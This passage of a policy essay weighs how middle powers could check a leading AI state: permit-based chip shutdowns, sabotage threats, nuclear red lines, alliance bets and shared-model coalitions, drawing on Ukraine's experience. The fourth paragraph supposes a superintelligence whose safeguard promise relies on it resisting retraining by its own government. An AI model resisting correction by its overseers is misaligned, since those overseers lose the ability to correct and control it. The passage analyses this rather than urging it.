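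The threat to switch off an AI leader's chips would be more credible if the switch worked by default. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage mentions remotely deactivating the chips of states that break agreed safety rules. If chips needed a new permit every month, the permit issuer could shut them down by doing nothing, and the leader would have to take the dangerous step of forcing it to issue one. It is hard to see why an AI leader would accept such chips unless it still badly needed the suppliers and had promised to behave well anyway.

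**Sabotage.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter dangerous AI projects by spying on them and threatening to disrupt them. Great powers might restrain each other this way, and smaller countries would benefit without having any say. A non-nuclear state that tried it alone would be attacking one of a nuclear power's most valuable assets. Ukraine did attack Russia's nuclear bombers and suffered only conventional retaliation, but it was already under invasion and had less to lose than a country at peace. Such a country's patron would surely tell it not to try.

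Even a middle power with its own nuclear weapons would have trouble using them to stop an AI programme. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that such a power's red lines would be "both hazy and terminal". The power could not specify exactly which advance in AI would cross them, and its only response would be nuclear war. Russia's red lines in Ukraine were also hazy, but Russia could respond with bombing or a new missile when one was crossed.

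Forethought's fallback is for the leading state to build its superintelligence so that it will never help attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. This is the only measure on the list that entirely avoids Ukraine's problem, because it doesn't depend on a patron's courage. Forethought concedes that a binding arrangement would require the United States to hand political and military power permanently to AI, and that other countries could hardly verify it. A state that planned to coerce its neighbours would have no reason to agree, and one that agreed but later changed its mind would try to retrain the system. The promise would then depend on the AI's ability to resist its own government.

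*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins the AI race. If, with invented numbers, the patron has a 50 percent chance of winning, an 80 percent chance of keeping control of its AI, an 80 percent chance of avoiding a great war and a 70 percent chance of respecting its ally afterwards, the wager has about a 22 percent chance of success. If the patron wins but does not respect its ally, the ally has no remedy. Ukraine has depended on Washington less completely than this, because European governments could replace some of the American aid.

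Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers gain more from trusted partnerships, in which each contributes what it does best, than from trying to be independent in AI. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that several countries develop advanced AI together. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States, but a defender may need only AI good enough to keep its own forces hard to find and its networks running.

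Decisions about German tanks and British missiles for Ukraine were delayed because both waited on Washington, and a coalition that shares an AI model could face similar delays. If every member has to approve each use of the model in wartime, the most frightened government can block it for all of them. The members could instead decide in peacetime, before anyone has threatened them, to give each country its own copy and the right to use it in self-defence.
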